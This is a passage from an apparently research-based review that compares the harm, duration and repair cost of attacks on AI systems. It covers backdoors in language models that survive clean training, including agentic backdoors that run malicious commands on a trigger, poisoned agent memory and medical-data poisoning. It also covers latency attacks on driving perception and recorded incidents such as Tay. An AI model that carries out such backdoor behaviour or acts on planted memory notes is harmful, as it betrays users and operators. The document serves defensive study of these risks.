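The jailbreaking result contradicts *Sleeper Agents*, for at least two possible reasons. Safety training includes many harmful requests, so it works directly against the planted behaviour. The models had also received only 5% of a full training run and may have been too weak to give coherent harmful answers. When the trigger was present, they often wrote confused text, so the poison's effect had not entirely disappeared.

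Newer experiments suggest that more complicated behaviour can last through clean training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes a backdoor that made agents run a malicious command when a request contained a certain kind of file path. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor worked on 92.0% of test prompts after the first stage of clean training, and two more stages barely changed the rate (91.3%, then 92.7%). The final rate was lower in the smaller models, at 51.9% in the middle one and 13.1% in the smallest.

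For these rates, a prompt counts as a success if the agent runs the command in at least one of 32 attempts. If every prompt were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7%. A rare string of symbols was a much weaker trigger than a file path, with a final rate of 10.5%. When the attackers cut the poison for this trigger to 2,500 documents, the rate was 1.4%, measured in a single training run.

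Backdoors in federated learning tend to be less durable. Vassilev and colleagues write that most fade if the malicious participants stop sending updates, because honest updates gradually overwrite them. Attackers can make them last longer by using parameters that the other participants rarely change.

All these experiments measure how well a backdoor survives further training, not how long it remains in service. A developer who replaces a model after six months also removes its backdoor, unless the next model trains on the same poisoned data. T therefore depends partly on whether developers reuse old datasets, and experiments with a single model provide no evidence about that.

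### Removing a backdoor without replacing the model

Repair would take much less work if developers could remove a backdoor and keep everything else. One method is pruning, which deletes parts of a network. It should work if the backdoor depends on fewer parts than the model's general abilities do.

Hughes and colleagues found that this was true of some backdoors. They deleted half the attention heads, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another. Backdoors that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests then worked about 10% of the time, down from 21%. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell to about 75% of their earlier level. Because guessing alone earns 25% of the marks, that figure understates the loss. The models kept only about 60% of their advantage over guessing.

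Pruning did worse against backdoors that made answers hostile in tone. Deleting half of the models' parts reduced the backdoors' success rate from 46% to about 26%, but the exam score fell from 58% to 44%. Deleting 90% left the models scoring no better than chance on the exam, yet the backdoors worked between 61% and 81% of the time.

Locating the part of the network that recognises a trigger may not help much either, because the defender may still not know which part to remove. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features did stop it.

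*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a more promising method, latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training instead of its input. It improved removal in the models tested without requiring developers to know the trigger. Reese and colleagues still conclude that complete removal is unsolved, because defenders cannot be sure that nothing remains. For a system where mistakes are dangerous, that uncertainty is a strong reason to replace the model, which keeps R high.

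### Restarting a server and replacing a model

The usual repairs differ mainly in how much the operator needs to know about the attack:

| Attack | First response | Lasting repair | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash attack | Restart the server and block the sender | Install corrected software | The attacker can repeat the attack until then |
| Resource exhaustion | Block the sender | Change the limits and the queueing, or add machines | The attacker can open new accounts |
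| Adversarial input | Block the input | Adversarial training | It removes only part of the weakness |
| Availability poisoning | Go back to the previous model | Remove the poison and retrain | The previous model has to be clean |
| Targeted poisoning or a backdoor | Withdraw the model | Find the poison, remove it and retrain | The operator may not know when the poison arrived or whether any is left |

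Restoring an older model can make poisoning almost as cheap to repair as an outage. Suppose the company in the opening example has a clean older model and can switch to it for $20,000 instead of paying $300,000 for a replacement. The 90-day poisoning then costs $1,100,000, and a poisoning would have to last 1,200 hours, or 50 days, to do as much harm as the outage.

However, the company has to know which older model is clean. If accuracy collapsed on Tuesday, Monday's model is a reasonable choice. A backdoor has no such visible start, and if the poison entered the data a year before anyone noticed, every model trained since then may contain the backdoor.

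Retraining on the same data would reproduce the fault, so the developer has to find the poison first. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, in which investigators trace an attack detected in use back to the training examples that caused it. In principle, they could remove half the data sources, retrain, see whether the fault remains, and then repeat the process on whichever half contained the poison. If all the poison came from one of 1,024 sources, ten rounds would identify it. Ten rounds of training are feasible for a spam filter but not for a large language model, so practical methods must estimate each example's effect with less computation. Any such method also needs a detected example of the attack and a complete copy of the training data, which a company that downloaded its model from a third party doesn't have.

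Like the effects of poisoning, an unpoisoned model's weakness to adversarial inputs is in its parameters, so restarting the server does not remove it. Vassilev and colleagues report that stronger attacks have defeated many proposed defences. An attacker who finds a reliable adversarial input can use it until the operator blocks it or changes the model, so T can be long for this kind of attack too. Poisoning clearly outlasts only crashes and overloads, and even a flaw that lets attackers crash a server can remain for years if nobody updates the server.

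### Poisoned agent memory

Attacks on agents that keep notes from one session to the next fall between the two. An agent might record that a customer prefers a certain supplier and read the note again weeks later. If an attacker gets a false note into that memory, the agent may act on it in every later session, and restarting the software doesn't help. But the model's parameters haven't changed, so deleting the note ends the attack without retraining.

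Under the definitions used here, this is an attack on the running system, although researchers often call it memory poisoning. Its T is long, like a backdoor's, but its R can be close to that of a restart. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* lists memory attacks among those that require access ordinary web users lack. That is less convincing for an agent that takes notes on the web pages or emails it reads, because anyone who writes one of those pages may be able to influence the notes.

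Repair takes more than deleting the false note if the agent has used it to write others. An operator who has recorded where each note came from can remove everything derived from the false one. Without such records, the safest repair is to clear the whole memory, which also destroys the useful notes.

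## What happens to those who depend on the system

The harm an attack does to users also depends on D, the damage per hour while the attack is working. A model's accuracy is a poor measure of D, because a wrong answer does no damage if nobody acts on it, and a correct answer can do a lot of damage if it comes too late. Some researchers have therefore looked beyond accuracy and studied the medical information a poisoned model produces, whether a car with slow perception crashes, and how much less work people do when an AI service goes down.

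### Medical answers from a poisoned model

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of The Pile, a popular training dataset, with false medical articles. GPT-3.5 wrote the articles, which covered 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. Tangermann reports in *Poison the AI Well* that producing 150,000 of them took a day.

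The team trained six models, similar in design to the older GPT-3, on corrupted versions of the dataset. According to Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, medical experts checked 5,400 passages written by the models for misinformation. The poisoned models produced more harmful text than a model trained on the original data, even on medical subjects that the false articles did not cover. One false claim was that metoprolol, a drug for high blood pressure, can also treat asthma. Drugs of this type can narrow the airways, so a patient with asthma who followed that advice could become seriously ill.

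Alber and colleagues then looked for the smallest dose that still had an effect. They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. Harmful content rose by 4.8%. Carew, a clinician who summarised the study, gives a p-value of 0.038, which means that a difference this large would appear about 4% of the time if the poison had no effect. This is fairly weak evidence that the smallest dose had an effect, and it comes from a single dataset.

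The practical effect of the 4.8% rise depends on whether it is relative or in percentage points. TechSpot reports that just over 7% of the answers were wrong at this dose. A rise of 4.8 percentage points would add 48 harmful answers per 1,000, while a 4.8% increase relative to a rate of about 7% would add about three.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. A general medical exam probably has too few questions on vaccines to reveal a fault confined to that subject. Later training on example instructions did not remove the fault, and Zhang and colleagues also found that planted beliefs survive such training.

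The safeguard that Alber and colleagues propose checks the model's answers instead of its training data. It picks out medical phrases and compares them with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful passages caught (recall) with the share of flagged passages that are really harmful (precision), was 85.7%:

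F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The safeguard had a recall of 91.9%, and its precision works out to about 80%, so about one in five warnings was a false alarm. Alber considers the safeguard a temporary patch and wants developers to test medical assistants in randomised trials before using them with patients.

The experiment measured harmful text, not harm to patients, so it gives only part of D. The rest depends on how many people act on the bad advice. Ordinary mistakes can also hide the planted ones. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4, now an old model, summarised 100 emergency visits, and only 33 of the summaries had no mistakes. A doctor who found one more error in those summaries would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

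### How late a correct answer can be

A car has to react before it reaches whatever is in front of it. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, give its stopping distance as:

stopping distance = v² / 2a + vL

Here v is the car's speed, a is its maximum deceleration, and L is the delay between the camera capturing an image and the car acting on it. The car travels a distance vL before it begins to brake.

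Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. A pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, and the model identifies the pedestrian correctly every time:

| Delay | Distance before braking | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1.4 m | 13.7 m | The car stops in time |
| 1.08 seconds | 15.1 m | 27.4 m | The car hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h |
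| 2.5 seconds | 35.0 m | 47.3 m | The car hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h |

At this speed the car reaches the pedestrian in about 1.8 seconds. If the model's answer takes longer than that, the collision is the same as if the model had not detected the pedestrian. A shorter delay does less damage than a complete miss because the car slows down before impact.

Weng and Yun tested the effect of delay in a driving simulator, without any attack. With up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, cars collided in 0% to 25% of runs, depending on the network. With 200 milliseconds, they collided in 83% to 100%. Each figure comes from only a handful of runs. At the longer delays the car also received new commands less often, which may have caused some of the collisions.

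### Attacks that slow a car's perception

Attackers can cause much longer delays than these. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacks the software that follows objects from one camera frame to the next. When an object disappears, the software keeps it in memory for a while in case it is only briefly hidden. SlowTrack alters the images so that phantom objects appear in one part of the picture and then in another, and the software has to keep them all in memory and compare them with every new detection.

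If the software accepts at most N objects per frame and keeps lost ones in memory for R frames, it may have to make about R × N² comparisons per frame. With hypothetical values of 100 objects and 30 frames, that is 300,000 comparisons, compared with 10,000 if it kept objects from only one frame.

Ma and colleagues tested whether the delays cause crashes by adding them to Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, and running it in a simulator. In one scenario another car changed lanes, and in the other the self-driving car came to a junction with a stop sign. They ran each scenario ten times for every combination of attack and tracking system. The table shows the processing time per frame on one type of graphics card and the average crash rate over the two scenarios. Phantom Sponges and Overload are older attacks that target only object detection.

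| Tracking system | Phantom Sponges | Overload | SlowTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 0.20 s, 15% | 0.41 s, 35% | 1.08 s, 95% |
| FairMOT | 0.36 s, 20% | 0.91 s, 40% | 1.73 s, 100% |
| ByteTrack | 0.19 s, 0% | 0.43 s, 40% | 0.62 s, 85% |
| BoT-SORT | 2.46 s, 45% | 3.20 s, 50% | 4.10 s, 100% |

SlowTrack caused crashes in 95% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for the older attacks and none without an attack. The experiment simulated the delay instead of feeding altered images to the car, so the crashes are evidence about the effect of delay, not of phantom objects.

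However, the processing times do not fully explain the crash rates. Phantom Sponges slowed BoT-SORT to 2.46 seconds per frame and caused crashes in 45% of runs, while SlowTrack slowed ByteTrack to only 0.62 seconds per frame and caused crashes in 85% of runs. The times come from recorded street videos, so they may not match the delays in the simulator. Ma and colleagues also knew the object detector's parameters, and they were unsure whether SlowTrack would work on a real road.

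In *SlowPerception*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), much the same team, moved the attack into the physical world by projecting patterns onto surfaces near the car. This caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds. In simulators, the attack led to collisions or missed stop signs 97% of the time on average, while the older attacks caused neither. The attacker still needed the detector's parameters and had to get a projector close to the car, for example on another vehicle or a drone.

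Some cars can share what their sensors detect, which lets an attacker slow another car's software by radio. In *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), a compromised car sends data that makes the victim's software propose far more objects than are there. The software then compares the proposals in pairs to remove duplicates. In one system, the average number of proposals rose from 44 to 1,236, creating roughly 800 times as many pairs. On hardware from a test vehicle, every frame took more than 3 seconds to process, over twice the 1.5 seconds that the researchers treat as the limit for avoiding a collision.

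The same researchers point out that jamming the radio would do less harm, because the car would go back to using its own sensors, though these have a shorter range. An outage the car can detect may therefore be safer than a slow reply it keeps waiting for. A time limit on shared data should give some protection against the slower attack too, provided the car's own perception can take over at once.

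Delay can also mislead a person who helps control a car. *LAVQA* (2025) describes a system that estimates collision risk for someone in this role. In a right-turn test with a delay of at least 300 milliseconds, the system did not rate the risk as high until the collision had happened.

General-purpose AI models are much slower still. In *DrivingBench* (2026), several of them drove a real Toyota Corolla, which kept moving while they computed the next command. The median time before a new driving command was 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra and 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. By the time the car accepted one of Astra's commands, it had typically travelled about 4 metres since the model's last picture. At 50 km/h, a car travels 68 metres in 4.9 seconds, so models this slow have no margin for an attack that makes them reason longer.

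Attackers can also plant such a delay during training. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a driving model answer late when a chosen reflection appears in the camera image.

### What people lose when an AI service goes down

Researchers can use accidental outages to study the loss of a service. An outage usually has little to do with what a particular user is doing that day, so they can compare work during the outage with work at other times. An attacker who stopped the same service for the same hours would deprive the same people of it, so the harm from an accident is a reasonable estimate of D for an attack. The estimate may be too low, because an attacker can choose the busiest hour or stop the backup service too. Accidents provide no evidence about P, the chance that an attack succeeds.

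Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, collected 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026. At the main model developers, 709 outages lasted between one hour and a day, averaging about 3.6 hours. Wu compared these outages with the work of people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a blockchain that publicly records both new programs and the trades they make.

On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of normal. It was 66% two days later and rebounded on the third day, so developers seem to have postponed some of the work. Programs already in use kept trading as usual because they could run without the AI service.

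Wu also cites estimates that AI assistants increase the number of tasks software developers complete by about a quarter. If an outage removed only that gain, output would fall to 1/1.25, or 80% of normal. The actual drop was larger, which suggests that some developers waited for the assistant to come back, although newer assistants may also be more useful than those in the estimates. In another study Wu cites, customer-support workers who had used an assistant for several months kept their faster pace even when it went down, probably because they had learned from it.

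Investors also trade less during outages. Singapore Management University describes a study in which trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level while ChatGPT was down. The effect was stronger for companies with fresh news, which gives investors more to interpret. The university compares this with a drop of 3% to 7% on the first full day of a power cut affecting 0.5% of US electricity customers. The comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT matters more than electricity, because a ChatGPT outage can affect every user. For small investors, *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by He, reports a fall of 5.6%.

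Fewer trades are not necessarily a loss, since an investor can often trade later and some trades lose money. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) comes closer to measuring a loss. It found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 3% to 5% a year more than others after adjusting for risk, and it used ChatGPT outages to check that AI was the cause. For a hypothetical $1 billion fund, a 4% advantage is worth $40 million a year, so an outage that removed all of it would cost the fund about $110,000 a day. Other kinds of fund did not gain significantly from AI, so on average they would lose little in an outage.

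A longer interruption began in Italy on 31 March 2023, when the country's data protection authority banned ChatGPT. The ban lasted a month. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in Italian companies more exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. The effect was larger for smaller and newer companies. But share prices reflect what investors expect in future years, and nobody knew at first how long the ban would last. The 9% therefore doesn't measure one month's lost work, and it probably overstates the cost of a short attack.

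### Comparing a spam filter, a medical assistant and a car

The damage depends on whether people notice a failure, since they can then stop relying on the system. It also depends on whether they have an alternative and how soon they must act. When many systems share a model, an outage stops them all at once, while a corrupted model can push all their users towards the same mistake. Slides by He report herding among investors who use ChatGPT, so false information about a company could make many of them buy or sell together.

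These conditions differ between the three systems, and so does the attack that does the most damage per hour:

| | Spam filter | Medical assistant | Automated vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people notice wrong answers? | Yes, once senders complain or users check their junk mail | Often not, because false advice can sound confident | Perhaps only when it is too late |
| What can they use instead? | Unfiltered mail | Reference works and colleagues | Other sensors or an emergency stop, if there is time |
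| How soon must someone act? | Usually within hours | Minutes to days | Often within a second |
| Who may share the model? | All customers of a mail service | Every hospital that buys the assistant | A whole fleet |
| Which attack does most damage per hour? | Poisoning that blocks normal mail | Any attack that causes harmful advice | Delay or a wrong answer, depending on the situation |

Suppose an office's spam filter handles 1,000 normal messages and 1,000 spam messages a day. If the filter stops and the mail still arrives, the staff have to delete the spam themselves, which takes 33 minutes at two seconds a message. If poisoning makes the filter block 36% of normal mail, as in the SpamBayes attack, the staff have to search 1,360 blocked messages to find the 360 real ones. That takes 45 minutes at the same rate, and they may miss an urgent message before they know there is a problem. Poisoning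 does more harm in this case, but it would do less than a crash that stopped all mail for a day.

Losing an AI medical assistant for an hour may do little harm if doctors can manage without it. Artsi and colleagues describe a trial with 50 doctors in which access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnoses or save time. Doctors may rely more on today's better models, and an outage could do serious harm at a clinic with no doctor on duty. But in an ordinary hospital, harmful advice is a greater danger than an outage.

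Suppose staff ask an assistant 1,000 questions a day about a poisoned subject and catch nine in ten of the harmful answers. On the higher reading of the 4.8% rise, poisoning would add 48 harmful answers a day, and about five of them would reach patients. On the lower reading, it would add three a day, and one would reach a patient about every three days. A three-hour outage would leave staff with about 125 questions to look up elsewhere, which is inconvenient but safer for most patients.

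This ranking puts wrong answers above outages, but it doesn't mean that poisoning is worse than other causes of wrong answers. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes tests of nine leading models with more than a million prompts. Without any poisoned training data, the models sometimes repeated false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, malicious instructions in the material a model reads are often a more pressing problem than data poisoning for assistants that retrieve documents or act as agents.

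In a moving car, a two-second delay can do as much damage as a wrong answer, and both leave a person little time to intervene. A complete failure may be less dangerous than either if the car detects it and can stop safely. If a fleet's software fails while the cars are parked, passengers are delayed but not hurt. The number of victims depends on how the attack spreads. A projector affects the cars that pass it, while a backdoor in a shared model could affect a whole fleet, but only where the trigger appears.

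## What recorded attacks show

Almost all the attacks described so far were experiments. Real attackers have also tried to corrupt training data, overload AI services and get past detectors, but the public accounts are short and often leave out the method or the loss. Some of the best-known poisoning cases may not have changed a model.

### Poisoning cases

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. Users got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft apologised the same week in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but did not describe the vulnerability.

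MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classes the attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay as poisoning. According to ATLAS, Tay used its conversations as training data, and attackers used a "repeat after me" command to fill those conversations with abuse. Tay then began to repeat the abuse unprompted to other users. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016) reports that some of the offensive tweets were repetitions on command and others were Tay's own. Only Tay's own tweets could be evidence of poisoning, because a chatbot can repeat a sentence on command without learning anything. Neither source gives the number of these tweets. The attack also led to a loss of service, because Microsoft took Tay offline.

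The attempts on Gmail's spam filter are better evidence that attackers try to poison training data. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes advanced groups of spammers who reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn to let such messages through. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say that any worked.

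Bursztein's advice suggests why the attacks may have failed. He recommends that developers limit how many examples each user can contribute, compare a new filter with the old one on the same traffic, and refuse to launch a filter that fails on a fixed set of checked messages. If a spammer with 1,000 accounts reports 1,000 messages from each, a limit of ten per account cuts the false labels from a million to 10,000.

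The third case concerns VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files and security companies share samples. Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, somebody had used a program that rewrites code to make many variants of one original. The variants had the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. Some did not run but were still classified as ransomware.

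If security companies train on such labels, their detectors may learn to flag harmless files. But a detector can also flag a broken variant without any retraining, because the variant resembles the original. According to a copy of the original case entry hosted by Hack Liberty, this was poisoning and affected several companies' labels, but the source given is "None". There is fairly good documentation of the uploads but not of their effect on any model.

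Since 2025, researchers have also studied propaganda written for chatbots to find. According to ExecutiveGov, the Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites and social media accounts, tried to make AI models repeat Russian disinformation. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found that popular chatbots cite the network's sites.

A citation suggests that the chatbot looked the page up while answering, which would make this an attack on the running system. The provider could then stop it by blocking the sites, without retraining. The reported citations do not show whether the propaganda also affected training. To find out, researchers could ask the same questions with web search switched off and compare the answers with those of a model trained before the sites appeared.

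Some activists openly call for people to poison public data to make future models less useful. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes plans to flood the web with misleading text, and artists' use of Nightshade, a tool that subtly alters pictures to make them harder for AI systems to learn from. The article notes that AI companies filter their data, and it names no commercial model that the movement has damaged. Smaller models for hospitals or banks may be easier targets because their developers often use narrower datasets and run fewer checks.

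Attackers do not yet seem to plant false notes in an agent's memory often. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* quotes a security specialist who says that most of the known cases were demonstrations by researchers.

### Outages and stolen computing power

ChatGPT had repeated outages on 8 and 9 November 2023. OpenAI attributed them to abnormal traffic that looked like a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a service with requests at once. A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility.

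The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted new sign-ups to its chatbot on 27 January 2025, citing "large-scale malicious attacks". Existing users could still log in. The chatbot had just become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, so ordinary demand may have caused some of the disruption. DeepSeek did not explain how it distinguished malicious traffic from ordinary demand.

The outages that Wu collected for 2025 and 2026 don't prove that attacks took place, because an outage alone doesn't reveal whether somebody caused it on purpose. An attacker could have used the flaws in vLLM and Ollama that developers fixed in 2025 to crash those programs, but the flaws aren't evidence that anyone did so.

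In a smaller case that MITRE describes, someone looking for weaknesses in MathGPT, an application that solved mathematical problems by writing and running code, asked it for a calculation that never ends. This single request made the application stop responding until its server restarted. MITRE mentions no lasting damage.

Other attackers want to use an AI system's computing power rather than shut it down. From September 2023, intruders took over computers running Ray, a program for spreading AI work across many machines, because Ray did not require a password and some owners had left it open to the internet. In May 2024, security researchers reported that criminals were using stolen login details to run language models at the owners' expense and sell access to others. Both cases look like resource exhaustion on the victim's bill, but MITRE does not report how much service, if any, was lost.

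### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research team's model. It later sued the intern, alleging code tampering. The company said its commercial products were unaffected and called media reports of large losses exaggerated.

This attack disrupted training, but ByteDance's accusation doesn't imply that anyone used false training examples, so it isn't clearly data poisoning. It doesn't fit well as an availability attack either, because the people who lost time were researchers, not customers. It would count as poisoning if attacks were sorted only by the stage at which they happened, but sorting them by effect would put it closer to an outage.

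### Phishing pages that got past a detector

The best-documented attacks on running models are attempts to avoid detection. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues examined 100 phishing pages (fake websites made to steal passwords) that had got past a commercial detector. The detector used deep learning to check whether a page looked like a known brand's site. The criminals had used simple image tricks, such as blurring, cropping or leaving out a logo, and the pages showed no sign of the step-by-step optimisation that researchers use.

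*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) explains that this kind of detector blocks a page when it is highly confident that the page imitates a brand, and lets the page through when its confidence is low. Human analysts check the cases in between. Security companies set these thresholds to avoid blocking legitimate sites, which lets more phishing through. One company had more than 9,000 "evasions" in a month.

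That number is not a count of adversarial inputs. Draganovic and colleagues attribute only some of the missed pages to deliberate alterations, and a detector also misses ordinary pages by mistake. A missed page does no harm, moreover, unless it deceives a person:

chance of success = chance of passing the detector × chance of deceiving the visitor

The team showed such pages to 126 people without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised others.

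Attackers in two other cases used equally simple methods. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several identical attachments, and hid the names of reputable websites in the first one to make the message look safe. MITRE lists a man who wore wigs in photographs for forged driving licences and then claimed unemployment benefits under stolen identities. The face-matching system accepted his selfies, and some of the claims went forward. MITRE calls this evasion of an AI model, but the system correctly matched his face to the licence photograph, and the deception depended mainly on the forged licence.

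### Known duration and loss

To compare these cases with the formula for expected harm, P × (D × T + R), one would need the duration, the damage and the cost of repair. Most of those figures are missing:

| Case | Duration | Known loss or effect | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | About a day online | As many as 96,000 tweets deleted, service suspended | The Hacker News |
| Gmail | At least four attempts over a few months | None given | Bursztein |
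| VirusTotal | Uploads within a short time | Wrong labels, no cost given | AVID |
| Pravda network | Not given | Citations by chatbots, no cost given | ExecutiveGov |
| ChatGPT | On and off for about a day | No figure published | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek | Not clear | Restricted sign-ups, no figure published | DeepSeek |
| Ray computers | At least seven months | Machines worth nearly $1 billion affected, which is not the loss | MITRE |
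| Stolen model access | Reported in May 2024, continuing in April 2025 | Up to $46,000 a day for one model, as a worst-case estimate | MITRE |
| ByteDance | Not clear | 8 million yuan claimed in court, about $1.1 million | ByteDance |
| Phishing pages | One month at one company | More than 9,000 pages missed, no cost given | Draganovic and colleagues |

One of the two sums of money is an estimate of what could happen, and the other is a claim by one side in a lawsuit. Neither comes from a clear case of data poisoning or an outage of a public service. The two longest-running cases with known dates, the Ray takeovers and the stolen model access, are also attacks on running systems.

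### What 139 practitioners had seen

Surveys can uncover attacks that never reach the press. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems or workflows. Twenty-four said yes, and the researchers sorted their descriptions as follows:

| What they described | Respondents |
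|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other ordinary attacks | 4 |
| Too vague to classify | 9 |

In one evasion report, job applicants sent spam to a recruitment system to learn what it rewarded. The other two concerned image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted were deliberate. One poisoning report said only that somebody had retrained systems to give false outputs. In the other, workers hired to label training data feared that automation would replace them, so they delayed the work or sabotaged it. The sabotage would count as poisoning if it involved false labels, but the delays would only hold up the project.

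The four ordinary attacks were two thefts of computing power, an intercepted connection between two workflows, and a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). One respondent had been hit "pretty hard" by criminals mining cryptocurrency. Grosse and colleagues also asked about the most pressing security problems, without mentioning any particular attack. They counted 35 answers about ordinary security and 21 about attacks on machine learning. Seven answers named poisoning and three named evasion. One respondent wrote that traditional cyberattacks still seemed the most common.

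Three reports of evasion and two of poisoning are too few to rank the two attacks. With 139 respondents, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.4% to 6% for evasion and 0.2% to 5% for poisoning. The researchers also recruited people through their own contacts and online groups, so the sample may not represent the industry. They asked about "circumvention", a word unlikely to make respondents think of outages.

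Respondents may also have confused accidents with attacks. One described something "kind of like a poisoning attack", in which a badly configured filter led to too many samples of one malware family and made a new model worse than the last. The later interviews with 72 practitioners found low awareness of attacks on machine learning, which suggests that this problem persists.

### Why incident databases give different totals

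The public databases are much larger than the survey, but they mostly count something else. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218. The two define an incident slightly differently. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news, and sometimes records a broad story alongside separate events.

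Repeated coverage inflates the totals further if researchers count reports rather than incidents. The AI Incident Database has 5,499 reports of 1,366 distinct incidents, or about four each, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). An outage that millions of people notice will probably produce more reports than a poisoned model at one company.

These databases cover harm in general. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) notes that journalists, users and researchers submit the entries in the AI Incident Database, which also cover discrimination and misinformation. The database's definition of an incident is an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, so a backdoor that nobody has found or triggered would not appear. Even known attacks can be hard to find. For example, the entry for Tay is titled after its offensive posts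 and does not mention poisoning.

Security databases have a different problem, because they include demonstrations. MITRE labels each case in ATLAS as an "Incident" or an "Exercise". Of the 13 consecutive entries numbered 19 to 31, ten are exercises, including one in which Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains. The other three are incidents, and none involved data poisoning: the Ray takeovers, the stolen model access and a set of models on the website Hugging Face that contained malware. These entries are only a small part of the catalogue, but anyone who ignored their labels would count ten demonstrations as real attacks.

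*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) blurs the distinction more seriously. It maps 834 published software flaws and calls groups of them poisoning "incidents" and extraction "campaigns". A flaw only makes an attack possible, so the map can't show how often attacks happen.

*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse et al., 2024) is a smaller collection but more useful for judging harm. It collects 32 AI security incidents and finds that many resulted from a failure to follow ordinary good practice in security and privacy. This agrees with the survey, although 32 publicly known cases cannot show what share of attacks stay secret.

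Companies disclose little about attacks on their machine learning systems. In 2020, Microsoft reported a "notable increase" in attacks on commercial systems over four years but gave no numbers. It also quoted a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 30% of cyberattacks on AI through 2022 would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial inputs, but the forecast gave no separate figure for poisoning. MITRE now runs a scheme in which organisations share anonymised incidents. This may help defenders, but outsiders cannot use the cases to build a public count.

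### What a fair count would need

The number of attacks that become public depends on how many victims notice and how many of those speak up:

public cases = actual cases × share noticed × share disclosed

Suppose attackers plant 50 backdoors and cause ten outages each year. Victims discover 5% of the backdoors and disclose a fifth of those, but they notice every outage and disclose half. On average, the public would hear of five outages a year and one backdoor every two years. Outages would seem ten times as common as backdoors, when they were actually a fifth as common.

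If there were 50 backdoors in a year and each independently had a 1% chance of becoming public, the chance that none did would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A year without a reported backdoor is therefore only weak evidence that there were none. It is also no evidence that there were 50, so people who believe that poisoning is widespread but undetected need another reason to think so.

A fair count would cover the same systems over the same period for every type of attack, and include attempts as well as successes. Bursztein reports attempts on Gmail but not how many succeeded, while the phishing figure gives the number of pages that got through but not the number of attempts, so neither is enough to calculate P. The count would also need to record whether each attack was deliberate, whether it changed training or only the running system, how long it lasted, and how much it harmed users and the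 operator. *Position* (2024) proposes a standard format for AI security incident reports that computers can read and link to existing databases. This would make cases easier to compare, but it would not uncover attacks that victims have missed.

Estimating how many models in use contain backdoors would require examining a random sample of them. Suppose inspectors ran Microsoft's backdoor scanner on 300 such models and found no backdoors. If the scanner detected backdoors as often as it did in the test where it caught 36 of 41, the inspectors could be 95% confident that no more than about 1.1% of models in use contained a backdoor of the kind used in that test.
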